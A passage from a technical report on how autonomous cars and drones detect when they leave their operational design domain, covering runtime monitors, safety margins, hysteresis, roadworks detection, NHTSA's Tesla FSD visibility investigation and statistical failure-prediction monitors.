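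However, the strict rule works only if the car can notice the condition. Take the earlier example of a burst water main, on a dry afternoon. With the four attributes in the example, a car travelling at 28 km/h on the flooded street has the values

(urban, 0, 28, not dark).

These attributes would have the same values if the street were dry, so any formula that uses only them must give the same answer in both cases, whatever its default rule. To tell the two cases apart, the car needs another attribute, such as the state of the road surface, and a sensor that can measure it.

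The developer could define the road surface as dry, wet or unrecognised, and permit only the first two. This excludes floods, ice and spilled oil without naming them. The rule still fails if the software classifies a flood as a wet road. In San Antonio, though, Waymo's software had detected water that might be impassable, so this rule might have stopped the car.

Torens and colleagues conclude that if no sensor can determine an attribute of the ODD, the system cannot safely use the AI component. Treating every statement with a missing value as false would be a dangerous way to apply this in the example. If the light sensor failed on the car travelling at 42 km/h, the program would treat "dark" as false. The combination of dark, raining and fast would then also be false, and the "not" in front of it would make the last part of the formula true, so the car would keep driving too fast in the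 dark.

The program should instead carry the value "unknown" through the calculation and treat the car as outside its ODD if the final answer is unknown. At 42 km/h, the answer is unknown, so the car has to slow down or stop. At 28 km/h, the formula is true whether it is dark or not, so the car can continue without its light sensor.

The strict rule also causes unnecessary exits. Suppose a car checks the surface every 100 metres, drives 100 kilometres a day, and fails to recognise an ordinary road in one check out of 1,000. It would leave its ODD once a day, and a fleet of 400 such cars would do so 400 times a day, possibly with a request for remote assistance each time. The developer could require three failed checks in a row, which would remove most of these false alarms if the errors were independent. But the car would then travel 200 metres between the first failed check and the third,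 which may be far enough to reach deep water.

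## How does a running system recognise the boundary?

A runtime monitor collects readings while a system operates, checks them against a specification, and rejects an output or triggers a response when a check fails. Even with a correct specification, the result can be wrong if a reading is late, inaccurate or about something slightly different from what the specification names.

### From a sensor reading to a verdict

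The DLR group that generated checks from a drone's ODD later tested a monitor in flight, as described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). A neural network again searched the camera image for people at the landing site, and its ODD had the same height range of 20 to 50 metres. The ODD also required a speed of at most 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside marked areas of an airfield.

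A drone's altitude reading has to be converted before it can be checked against the height limits. Suppose the satellite receiver gives an altitude of 215 metres. This is the height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so the software looks up the drone's position in a terrain map and finds that the ground there is at 180 metres. It subtracts this from the altitude to get 35 metres, and another program finds that the result is within the limits of 20 and 50 metres.

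Speed and camera angle go through similar comparisons. A "safety switch" then combines the results of all the comparisons with those of a separate check on the image itself, and treats the network's output as trustworthy only if every check passes.

The group's earlier triggers used a fixed offset that would have been wrong at another airfield. The terrain map replaces that offset, but it can also cause errors. If the map records only bare ground, the calculated height will be too large over a rooftop landing site. If the map gives elevations above sea level while the receiver measures height from the mathematical model, the result may be off by tens of metres, and the permitted range is only 30 metres wide.

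The group made 12 flights in October 2022, all but the first with mannequins on the ground. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits of the ODD, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand and compared the network's results with and without the images from outside the ODD.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
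|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Only those within the ODD | 96% | 87% |

Precision is the share of the network's detections that were real mannequins, and recall is the share of mannequins it found. The mannequin detector's ODD limits separated good performance from bad much better than the approach cone did for the runway detector. However, most flights outside the ODD went far beyond it. No flight was planned at a height between 40 and 80 metres, so the results do not show whether 50 metres is the right upper limit.

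Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues note that a hovering aircraft could check the same spot repeatedly, at up to 15 images a second. If the misses were independent, the network would overlook a mannequin in three consecutive images only about 0.2% of the time. But they probably aren't independent, because a mannequin that blends into the concrete in one image is likely to do so in the next.

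The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so it did not control the drone. The group's design shows the pilot the camera image, a warning light that comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a count of rejections in the last 30 seconds. Without the light, the pilot could mistake a rejected image with no detections for an empty landing site.

### When the sensor measures something else

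Some conditions in an ODD have no dedicated sensor, so the monitor has to use a proxy, a measurement of something related. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose ODD sets a maximum intensity of rain. The car already has a rain sensor for its automatic windscreen wipers, so the monitor treats the limit as reached when the wipers switch to their rapid setting. They consider this acceptable because the wipers speed up in lighter rain than the ODD's maximum.

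As a hypothetical example, the ODD might allow up to 10 millimetres of rain an hour, and the car might stop driving itself when its wipers speed up. If the wipers sped up at 7 millimetres an hour, the car would stop driving itself in rain that its ODD permits. If they sped up only at 12, it would keep driving itself in rain that its ODD forbids.

Comparing the two thresholds is not enough to show that the proxy is safe. A wiper sensor responds to water on a small patch of glass, so spray from a lorry can trigger it on a dry day. The reading may also fall when the car slows down for the rain, because a slower car runs into fewer drops each second. The engineers responsible for the wipers might later raise the threshold because drivers dislike the noise, without knowing that another team uses it as a safety limit.

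The DLR monitor's geofence, a virtual fence around part of the airfield, is also partly a proxy. The network was trained for a fairly uniform background, and the drone's position roughly indicates what the ground looks like. Fresh snow would change the background even if the drone stayed inside the fence.

A monitor may also use a simplified version of the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but whose monitor checks only that the wind is below 12 km/h. The lower limit gives some margin, but a wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 22 km/h would pass, even though the ODD excludes it. At the 12 km/h limit, the simplification works only if gusts stay below about 1.7 times the wind speed.

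### How large should the margin be?

Conditions can keep getting worse while a monitor processes its readings and the vehicle responds. A monitor that reacts at the exact limit will therefore react too late. For a condition that becomes dangerous as it falls, such as visibility, a developer can set the threshold with

threshold = limit + sensor error + rate of change × (detection delay + manoeuvre time).

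In this invented example, a driverless car's ODD requires visibility of at least 150 metres. Its sensor can be wrong by 20 metres, and visibility falls by 5 metres each second in a fast-forming fog bank. The monitor takes 4 seconds to detect the change, and the car needs another 10 seconds to pull over and stop.

| Part of the threshold | Calculation | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the ODD | | 150 m |
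| Sensor error | | 20 m |
| Fall during detection | 5 × 4 | 20 m |
| Fall during the manoeuvre | 5 × 10 | 50 m |
| Threshold | | 240 m |

In the worst case, the sensor reads 240 metres when visibility is 220. Fourteen seconds later, visibility has dropped to 150 metres and the car has just stopped.

With this margin, the car cannot drive when visibility is between 150 and 240 metres, although its ODD allows it to. If visibility on the route is below 150 metres for 40 hours a year and between 150 and 240 metres for another 60, the margin increases the time out of service from 40 hours a year to 100.

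A developer can recover some of those hours. SAE International's J3016 allows a Level 4 vehicle to operate outside its ODD while it carries out its fallback. If the developer can show that the car stops safely in thicker fog, the threshold no longer has to allow for the manoeuvre and drops to 190 metres. Reducing the sensor's error from 20 metres to 5 would also lower the threshold, but by only 15 metres.

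The car could also measure how quickly the fog is thickening instead of always assuming the fastest change. If visibility falls by 0.1 metres a second, the threshold would be about 171 metres. But two readings that are each wrong by up to 20 metres, taken 10 seconds apart, can misstate the rate by 4 metres a second, nearly as much as the fastest change in the example. Readings taken further apart would give a better estimate, but the car would have to wait longer for it.

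### Stopping a verdict from flickering

When visibility is close to the threshold, small errors in the readings can make the system's assessment switch between inside and outside the domain every few seconds. Hawkins and colleagues call this "flip-flopping". A car might start to pull over, rejoin the traffic and pull over again, or repeatedly ask a person to take control and then withdraw the request.

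Hysteresis prevents this by using a different threshold for each direction. In the fog example, the verdict could change to "outside" below 240 metres but return to "inside" only above 280 metres.

| Time | Reading | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 246 m | Inside | Inside |
| 5 s | 238 m | Outside | Outside |
| 10 s | 243 m | Inside | Outside |
| 15 s | 237 m | Outside | Outside |
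| 20 s | 262 m | Inside | Outside |
| 25 s | 276 m | Inside | Outside |
| 30 s | 284 m | Inside | Inside |

The verdict changes four times with one threshold and twice with two. The two thresholds are 40 metres apart because each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 20 metres. If the true visibility stays the same, two readings can differ by at most 40 metres, so sensor error alone cannot produce one reading below 240 metres and another above 280.

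The monitor can also keep the verdict at "outside" for a minimum time, such as one minute. Either method keeps the car out of service for longer after conditions have improved. Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless suggest biasing hysteresis towards recognising an exit early.

The DLR group made some of its flights at 20 metres, the lower limit of the ODD, where a slight movement of the drone could change whether the system judged it to be inside the ODD. Torens and colleagues recommend designing systems to avoid rapid switching between the two judgements. They also ask whether a system should ever turn an AI component back on during the same operation once the component has left its ODD. Keeping it off would eliminate the switching, but one brief gust could then disable the person detector for the rest of the flight.

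### Errors on the way out and on the way back

Hawkins and colleagues want developers to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each one, the monitor can make three kinds of error. It can report a result too early or too late, report a boundary that is not there or miss one that is, and keep reporting a result for too short or too long a time.

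| Situation | Timing | Accuracy | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside | The warning comes too late for the car to reach a lay-by | A dirty sensor triggers a warning on a clear day | One good reading cancels the warning while the fog is still thickening |
| Crossing | The car drives on for several seconds below 150 metres | The monitor misses the crossing altogether | A short gap in the fog restores the "inside" verdict |
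| Approaching from outside | The car prepares to set off too early | The monitor mistakes a gap between fog banks for the end of the fog | An old verdict persists, so the car is not ready when the fog clears |
| Re-entering | The car sets off just before visibility has recovered | A faulty reading sends the car into thick fog | The car stays parked long after the fog has gone |

A system that is late to detect that it is leaving its operational design domain will operate outside it, which can be dangerous. Late detection of its return mainly causes delay, although another vehicle may hit a car that is waiting on the hard shoulder.

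Testing can cover only some of these cases. Three conditions with 20 values each give 8,000 combinations, before testers vary the direction and speed of the change. The operating domain can also have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues mention a system that looks for tumours in medical images and is suitable only for patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85. Tests at 40 and 85 would not reveal a monitor that wrongly accepts a patient of 55. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend simulation and analysis as well as tests for complex boundaries.

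### Detecting roadworks with a camera

In *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios*, Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026) use objects in a camera image to infer the boundary at roadworks, where a car may have no single reading to compare with a limit. They adapted a neural network to recognise roadworks objects by training it further on the ROADWork dataset.

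For each frame, their software calculates the distance to the nearest such object and an area-weighted probability that roadworks are present. It then combines the two into an estimate of risk that also accounts for workers and work vehicles.

The network may misclassify an object in one frame and correct itself in the next, so the software smooths all three figures with an exponential moving average:

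sₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the new value, sₜ₋₁ is the previous average, and α is the weight of the new value. A small α suppresses false alarms but delays real ones.

To see the size of this effect, suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The monitor reports an exit when the average probability reaches 0.6. When roadworks come into view, the probability for each frame jumps from 0 to 0.9. (These numbers are invented, not taken from the study.)

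| α | Average after one false frame | Frames needed to report real roadworks | Distance travelled meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 5 | 7 m |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 22 | 31 m |

Subramanian and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, in which the car either approaches roadworks along a straight road or encounters them suddenly after a turn. The delay matters little on the straight road, but suppose the roadworks after the turn first become visible at 40 metres. With the braking figures from the earlier example of fog at night, the car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The delay increases this to 33 metres with an α of 0.2 and to 57 metres with an α of 0.05.

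The paper reports that its method can detect ODD exits in advance. The evaluation was qualitative and covered only two scenarios, so it cannot establish how often the method would miss roadworks or report them falsely. The method uses objects such as cones as a proxy for a changed road layout. A forgotten cone on the verge might therefore trigger an unnecessary exit, and roadworks might be harder to detect before workers have put out their cones.

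### Conditions beyond the car's sensors

A road operator may know about roadworks or a crash long before a car's camera can detect them. Kulmala (2023), in a presentation on the European research project TM4CAD, lists conditions that automated vehicles might need information about, including the road's friction, debris, crash scenes, work zones and flooding too deep for low vehicles. A report from the same project for the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR) specifies what information traffic centres and automated vehicles need to exchange, how quickly, and at what quality. It covers bad weather, roadworks and dispersing traffic jams on motorways.

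A server can evaluate some of this information for the car. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a map format in which a server combines data from infrastructure, vehicle fleets and, where needed, human supervisors, then marks each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a particular driving feature. The car must not activate the feature where it is prohibited. Where it is allowed, the car still checks conditions with its own sensors first, so either the server or the car can prevent activation.

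In the motorway diversion at the start of this report, a server could mark the minor road as prohibited before the car reached the slip road. Fleet data can reveal hazards that no official has reported yet, such as a burst water main, but only after a vehicle has encountered them without warning. On a quiet road at night, a second vehicle may arrive before the first has sent its data.

A delayed report can still be useful if it comes from far enough ahead. If a roadside station detects fog 2 kilometres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the car will reach the fog in 72 seconds. If the report takes 60 seconds to arrive, the car has 12 seconds left, just enough for the 10-second manoeuvre in the earlier example. If it takes 65 seconds, the car will enter the fog before it has stopped.

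Old data are much less useful for judging fast changes at the car's current position. If the visibility reading in the margin example came from a feed that was 60 seconds behind, the total detection delay would be 64 seconds instead of 4. The threshold would be

150 + 20 + 5 × (64 + 10) = 540 metres,

which would keep the car off the road in quite ordinary haze. The age that matters is that of the observation. A message that arrived two seconds ago may contain a friction measurement from 20 minutes earlier, so each message needs the time of the measurement as well as the time of sending.

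If the server sends messages only when there is a hazard, the car cannot distinguish a safe road from a broken connection. The server can solve this by regularly confirming that its information is still valid, so that a missing confirmation gives the car evidence that the feed is down.

The vehicle then needs a rule for what to do until new data arrives. If it treats every road as prohibited, one network failure could stop a whole fleet, as with the shared assistance centre in the previous section. If it treats its last clearance as permanent, it may drive onto a road that has since flooded. A compromise is to give each piece of information its own expiry time. The road type can remain valid for months, but a report that a low-lying street is free of water may be useless after ten minutes of heavy rain.

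The NDS Association's overview of the format does not explain what a car should do when the feed is late or lost. It describes clearance as a condition for activating a feature, but does not specify what should happen if a road becomes prohibited while the feature is driving on it.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Other sources of information are especially useful when the car's own sensors deteriorate. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial driving automation system that the driver must supervise at all times, relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. If the camera images are no longer clear enough, the car needs to detect this and warn the driver. Tesla developed software to do this when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. NHTSA calls the software a degradation detection system.

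NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency's review of Tesla's responses found more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

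These failures may be related, because glare that hides a vehicle can leave an image that looks like an empty road. Software that estimates visibility from the objects it detects would then miss the problem. DLR's drone tests suggest that measuring the image itself can help. For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. The planned height, speed and camera angle were within the ODD, and the image's brightness and saturation were close to normal. But the measure of edges never exceeded 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights within the ODD.

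Torens and colleagues tested only this one artificial fault, in good daylight. Fog and glare change an image in other ways and by varying amounts, so a fixed limit on edges might not detect them as clearly. (Detectors that learn what normal inputs look like are a separate approach.)

Tesla began to update its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting to NHTSA on a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when the update had been deployed or which vehicles had it.

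NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, expanding it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3,203,754 (NHTSA, 2026). In July, the agency asked Tesla for detailed evidence of how long the system takes to recognise that its view has become obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA, 2026). A developer needs these delays to calculate a margin. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in each second of delay.

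The letter also asks for the system's thresholds, its counts of misses and false alarms, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced unnecessary braking. A less sensitive detector will annoy drivers less often, but it may warn them later or not at all.

An alert can fail even if the detector works. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In a letter, NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether it studied the effect on drivers. Someone looking away from the screen could hear a chime but might not notice a yellow message. NHTSA also quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. A driver who believed the post would have less reason to watch for fog or glare.

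Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false alarms. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the case as an engineering analysis. No recall or closure of the case appears to have been announced by late November, so the defect remains an allegation.

The nine crashes show that the warnings can fail, but not how often. When the system detects fog in time and the driver takes over, there is no crash to report. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The agency has asked for the monthly mileage of Tesla's vehicles by model and driving mode. To calculate how often the warnings fail, it would also need to know how many of those miles were in glare, fog or dust.

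## Can statistical monitors catch what the written limits miss?

In DLR's drone tests, a measurement of the image revealed the blurred lens that checks of height, speed and camera angle could not detect. Statistical monitors extend this idea by using limits that a program derives from the training data or from a record of the model's correct and incorrect answers, rather than limits that engineers write by hand.

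Dario and colleagues add two types of statistical monitor to the rule-based monitors that check an ODD. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor examines only the input and rejects anything too unlike the training data, so it can run before the model does. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or final output for signs that the answer is wrong.

Many researchers call a method an OOD detector even when it uses features from inside the network. Dario and colleagues class such methods as out-of-model-scope monitors, because unusual features can come from a strange input or from the network's poor interpretation of an ordinary one.

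### Limits on brightness, colour and edges

The OOD monitor in the runway study reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation (the strength of its colours), entropy (how varied its pixels are) and the amount of edges. During development, a program calculates these numbers for every training image, fits a curve to each set of values and cuts off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls outside the remaining range.

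Four checks raise more false alarms than one. If each rejects 2% of ordinary images (1% at either end) and the four are independent, together they reject

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

The actual monitor rejected 19% of the undamaged test images. Dario and colleagues give 1% only as an example, so they may have used tighter limits, or the new runways may have looked different from the 22 in the training data.

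### Boxes around the network's features

The out-of-model-scope monitor uses box abstraction. For each runway it detects, the network produces a list of numbers in its last layer before the output. The program collects these lists from the training images, sorts them into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each number in each cluster. Each cluster's limits form a box. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection only if all its numbers lie within a single box. With two numbers per detection, a box might run from 2 to 5 on the first and from −1 to 1 on the second. If this were the only box, the monitor would accept (4, 0) and reject (4, 3).

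The program leaves out the lists that came from wrong detections, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) recommends. One of the paper's networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and even a few such outliers can greatly enlarge a box. With them left out, a box monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

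The method cannot catch cases where the network misses the runway altogether, because without a detection there is no list of numbers to check. The published precision and recall imply that the network made about 1,990 detections on 2,212 test images, so it must have detected nothing on at least about a tenth of them.

Other out-of-model-scope monitors reject an answer when the model's confidence in it is low, or when several models give different answers. Some check whether successive outputs are consistent. In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle, which is the kind of inconsistency these monitors are designed to detect.

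### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

Dario and colleagues judge every monitor by three measures. Let f(x) be the model's answer for image x, y the right answer, and m(x) the monitor's verdict, which is 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". For n test images:

safety gain = (number with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n

residual hazard = (number with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n

availability cost = (number with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n

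The safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor stops an error, and the residual hazard is the share on which it misses one. Together they equal the model's error rate without a monitor. A monitor that rejects every image has no residual hazard, so that measure means little without the availability cost.

### The runway experiment

The team tested the monitors on the same 2,212 images on which the detector had been wrong 20.2% of the time. The rule-based monitor checked only whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published measures.

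| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Cone and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
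| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Out of every 1,000 images, the three monitors together reject 408. The detector is wrong on 97 of these (about 24%) and right on 311. The system accepts the other 592, and the detector is wrong on 105 of them. The monitors stop nearly half of the detector's errors, but largely because they reject so many images. Rejecting 408 images at random would have stopped about 82 errors.

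Of the three monitors, the box monitor is best at picking out errors, which make up 38% of the images it rejects. Adding the other two rejects another 302 images in every 1,000 but lowers the error rate among accepted images only from 18.1% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues take the monitors to be complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors do catch different errors, but so would three filters that rejected images at random.

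A rejected image matters less if the camera takes another a moment later. The experiment treats each image separately, so it doesn't measure how often an aircraft would go without a usable image for long. The monitor may reject every image on an approach if something about the runway triggers it. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Noise and frosted glass

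They also ran the monitors on the degraded copies of these images, with five kinds of damage at three strengths each. The damage didn't change the aircraft's recorded position, so the approach-cone check could not detect it. Heavy random noise and a medium blur, like the view through frosted glass, produced contrasting results.

| | Heaviest noise | Medium frosted blur |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a monitor | 81.6% | 38.6% |
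| Images the OOD monitor rejected | 100% | 19% |
| Error rate among images it accepted | None accepted | 41% |
| Images the box monitor rejected | 13% | 17% |
| Error rate among images it accepted | 89% | 39% |

The OOD monitor handled the speckle noise perfectly. Speckle probably adds edges all over the picture, which takes it far outside the training range. Frosted blur mostly moves pixels short distances and barely changes the overall brightness and colour. The monitor rejected about as many blurred images as undamaged ones, although the detector's error rate had nearly doubled. The images the monitor accepted were slightly worse than average.

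The box monitor did badly on the noisy images. A likely reason is that it can only reject images in which the detector found something. If noise makes the detector find nothing in most images, any rejections must come from the rest, where the detector is more often right.

A highly sensitive monitor can also reject inputs that the system handles correctly. The OOD monitor rejected practically every image with the lightest noise, although the detector was still correct on 68% of them.

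These results come from synthetic images with simulated damage, one small detector and deliberately simple monitors. More elaborate monitors may do much better. Still, the blurred images show that a monitor can miss a change that badly affects the model if the change does not affect what the monitor measures.

### Is unfamiliarity a good sign of error?

In 2022, researchers commonly tested a monitor by mixing images from the model's own test set with images from elsewhere and counting how often the monitor told them apart. Guérin and colleagues objected that this tests whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, which is only a substitute for its purpose of stopping wrong answers.

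One argument against statistical monitors is that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. In one experiment, brightening a set of photographs in steps lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. At the first step, the pictures were visibly different from the training data, but the classifier was still right on four out of five. A monitor that rejected all of those pictures would mostly reject correct answers.

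They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which dataset each image came from. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. These sets covered new kinds of object, altered photographs and adversarial attacks. For new kinds of object, where the classifier cannot be right, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more for altered photographs and adversarial attacks. The errors it missed were on familiar images, which it accepts by definition.

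The share of errors a monitor misses also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 1,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector stops 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. If the classifier in use receives only ten unfamiliar images for every 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector stops ten of every 60 errors, or about 17%.

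Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they counted the errors each monitor caught instead of the unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore choose the wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopted their approach, counting a monitor as good if it rejected wrong answers and accepted right ones, whether or not the inputs were familiar.

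Newer evidence for their argument comes from *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), which tested how well monitors predict when a detector will miss a person in a photograph. It scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 50%. On ordinary photographs, three established OOD methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, while a monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures scored 92.9%.

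The comparison is somewhat unequal because only the second monitor was trained on examples of failures. It also compares the detector's representation of the scene with that of a separate, general-purpose vision network. But the OOD methods' scores are near random regardless of how the second monitor was trained.

Unfamiliarity was a better guide to failure when the images really were unusual. On cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other changed conditions, the best of the three OOD methods rose to 68.9%, while the trained monitor fell to 80.3%. OOD methods also don't need examples of failures, which a developer may not have for conditions no car has met yet.

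*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) concludes that OOD detectors are "fundamentally more than mere failure detectors", meaning that they do more than pick out images the model misclassifies. It tested 21 methods on 56 models and found that well-matched detectors could also tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model got wrong. This helps with detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Guérin's safety objection still stands, because a detector that separates those two groups gives lower alarm scores to the misclassified familiar images.

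Researchers also dispute whether OOD detectors can reliably detect even out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then showed it dogs. A standard detection method, which uses the classifier's internal features to measure distance from the training data, scored an AUROC of only 53.7%. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

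With larger models, using only the most informative features improved results by more than ten percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues could choose those features only because they already had the unfamiliar images, and features that suited one set of unfamiliar images did worse on others. Methods based on uncertainty have a different problem, because a model's uncertainty can be high for a blurred image of an ordinary cat and low when it classifies a dog as a cat.

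### Monitors trained to predict failure

Several newer monitors follow Guérin's approach of learning from a detector's actual mistakes. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) reads features from four depths of a camera-based detector and trains a small network to set the weight of each depth. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector that uses lidar (laser ranging). It summarises the detector's features over four successive frames, because an object often disappears from view gradually.

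In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) break the internal features of a network that processes runway images down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns respond to runway edges and markings, others to the style of a particular simulator or satellite image. Their monitor checks for 34 of the patterns and accepts an image only if enough of those 34 are present.

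| Monitor | What it had to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Missed people in ordinary photographs | 92.9% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Missed people in unusual styles and bad weather | 80.3% |
| Keser and Knoll | Missed road users in KITTI, a set of urban driving images | 84.2% and 91.2% |
| Keser and Knoll | Missed road users in BDD100K, a more varied set | 71.6% and 80.5% |
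| Yatbaz and colleagues | Missed road users ahead of the car, in lidar data | 70.4% |
| Valentin and colleagues | Images without a runway | 96% |

Keser and Knoll monitored two detectors, so they have two scores for each dataset. The tasks differ too much to rank the monitors, but both monitors with results on two kinds of data did worse on the more varied or unusual kind.

The 96% score comes from an easier test than the other scores. Valentin and colleagues cropped sections from landing images and tested whether their monitor could tell which ones contained a runway. They count an input as outside the model's scope when the features the network relies on are absent, whereas Guérin and colleagues count it as outside when the model's answer is wrong. An error of more than two pixels in placing the corners of a runway can put the aircraft's calculated position off by hundreds of metres. The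 network's typical error was 1.9 pixels, but the average was 4.4, so it must have been far off on some images that did contain a runway. The test does not show whether the monitor would reject those images.

An AUROC of 70% is less useful than it may sound. The lidar detector in the study by Yatbaz and colleagues missed at least one object in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15%. To catch 95% of those frames, the monitor also has to raise a false alarm on 75.9% of the frames with no missed objects. It would then reject about 4,740 frames, or 79% of the total. If it were set to catch only half of the frames with missed objects, it would reject 28% of all frames, and the error rate among the rest would fall to about 10.6%. That is a better trade-off than the three runway monitors achieved, though on a different task.

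A single-frame version of the monitor scored 68.6%, so using several frames helped only a little. A version that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead did almost as well as one that judged the current frame. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in that time. The early predictions may work partly because when the detector misses an object, it often still misses it a second later.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the AUROC. On one detector, Keser and Knoll's monitor had the highest AUROC but missed 21% of the images with errors at its chosen threshold. A simpler monitor with a lower AUROC missed 6%.

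All these scores also depend on the test data, which is a particular problem for detecting inputs outside a model's intended scope. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), developers have plenty of data from inside the scope to measure false alarms, but no representative sample of everything outside it, so they cannot properly measure how many outside inputs a monitor will catch.

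A rule about something measurable is easier to assess. In that work's example, the intended scope is Germany, and half of all out-of-scope cases involve a vehicle in another country. If a location check detects 99% of those, it catches at least

0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5%

of all out-of-scope cases. A safety engineer can examine both factors. There is no comparable calculation for a limit on image entropy.

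### Traffic situations that nobody has catalogued

A single image may look familiar even when the arrangement of the traffic is new. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, detect such arrangements without a trained model. Experts write a catalogue of known situations as logical formulas about lanes, cars and the distances between them. A situation σ is novel if it satisfies none of the catalogue's specifications:

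novel(σ) = ¬(σ satisfies S₁) ∧ ¬(σ satisfies S₂) ∧ … ∧ ¬(σ satisfies Sₘ).

This is the strict rule from the discussion of written boundaries, under which a system treats everything as outside unless someone has explicitly included it. The example catalogue has three situations on a two-lane motorway: the car is in the left lane, the car is in the right lane with no other car in range, or another car is at least 50 metres behind it in the left lane. In simulation, the monitor classified the situation at every time step. It classed everything as novel when the catalogue was empty, and recognised the three situations after the experts had added them.

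Saxena and colleagues built this monitor to decide which data a test vehicle should record, since the vehicle's sensors can produce about 5 gigabytes a second. In that role, a false alarm uses some storage space. If a driverless car used the same monitor to decide when to stop, it might end a trip because another car was 45 metres behind it, until an expert had added that situation too.

The specifications are written in logic that people can read, which makes mistakes easier to find. For instance, the published formula for the second situation appears to check the edges of the left lane instead of the right one. A reader could hardly find a similar mistake among a network's features.

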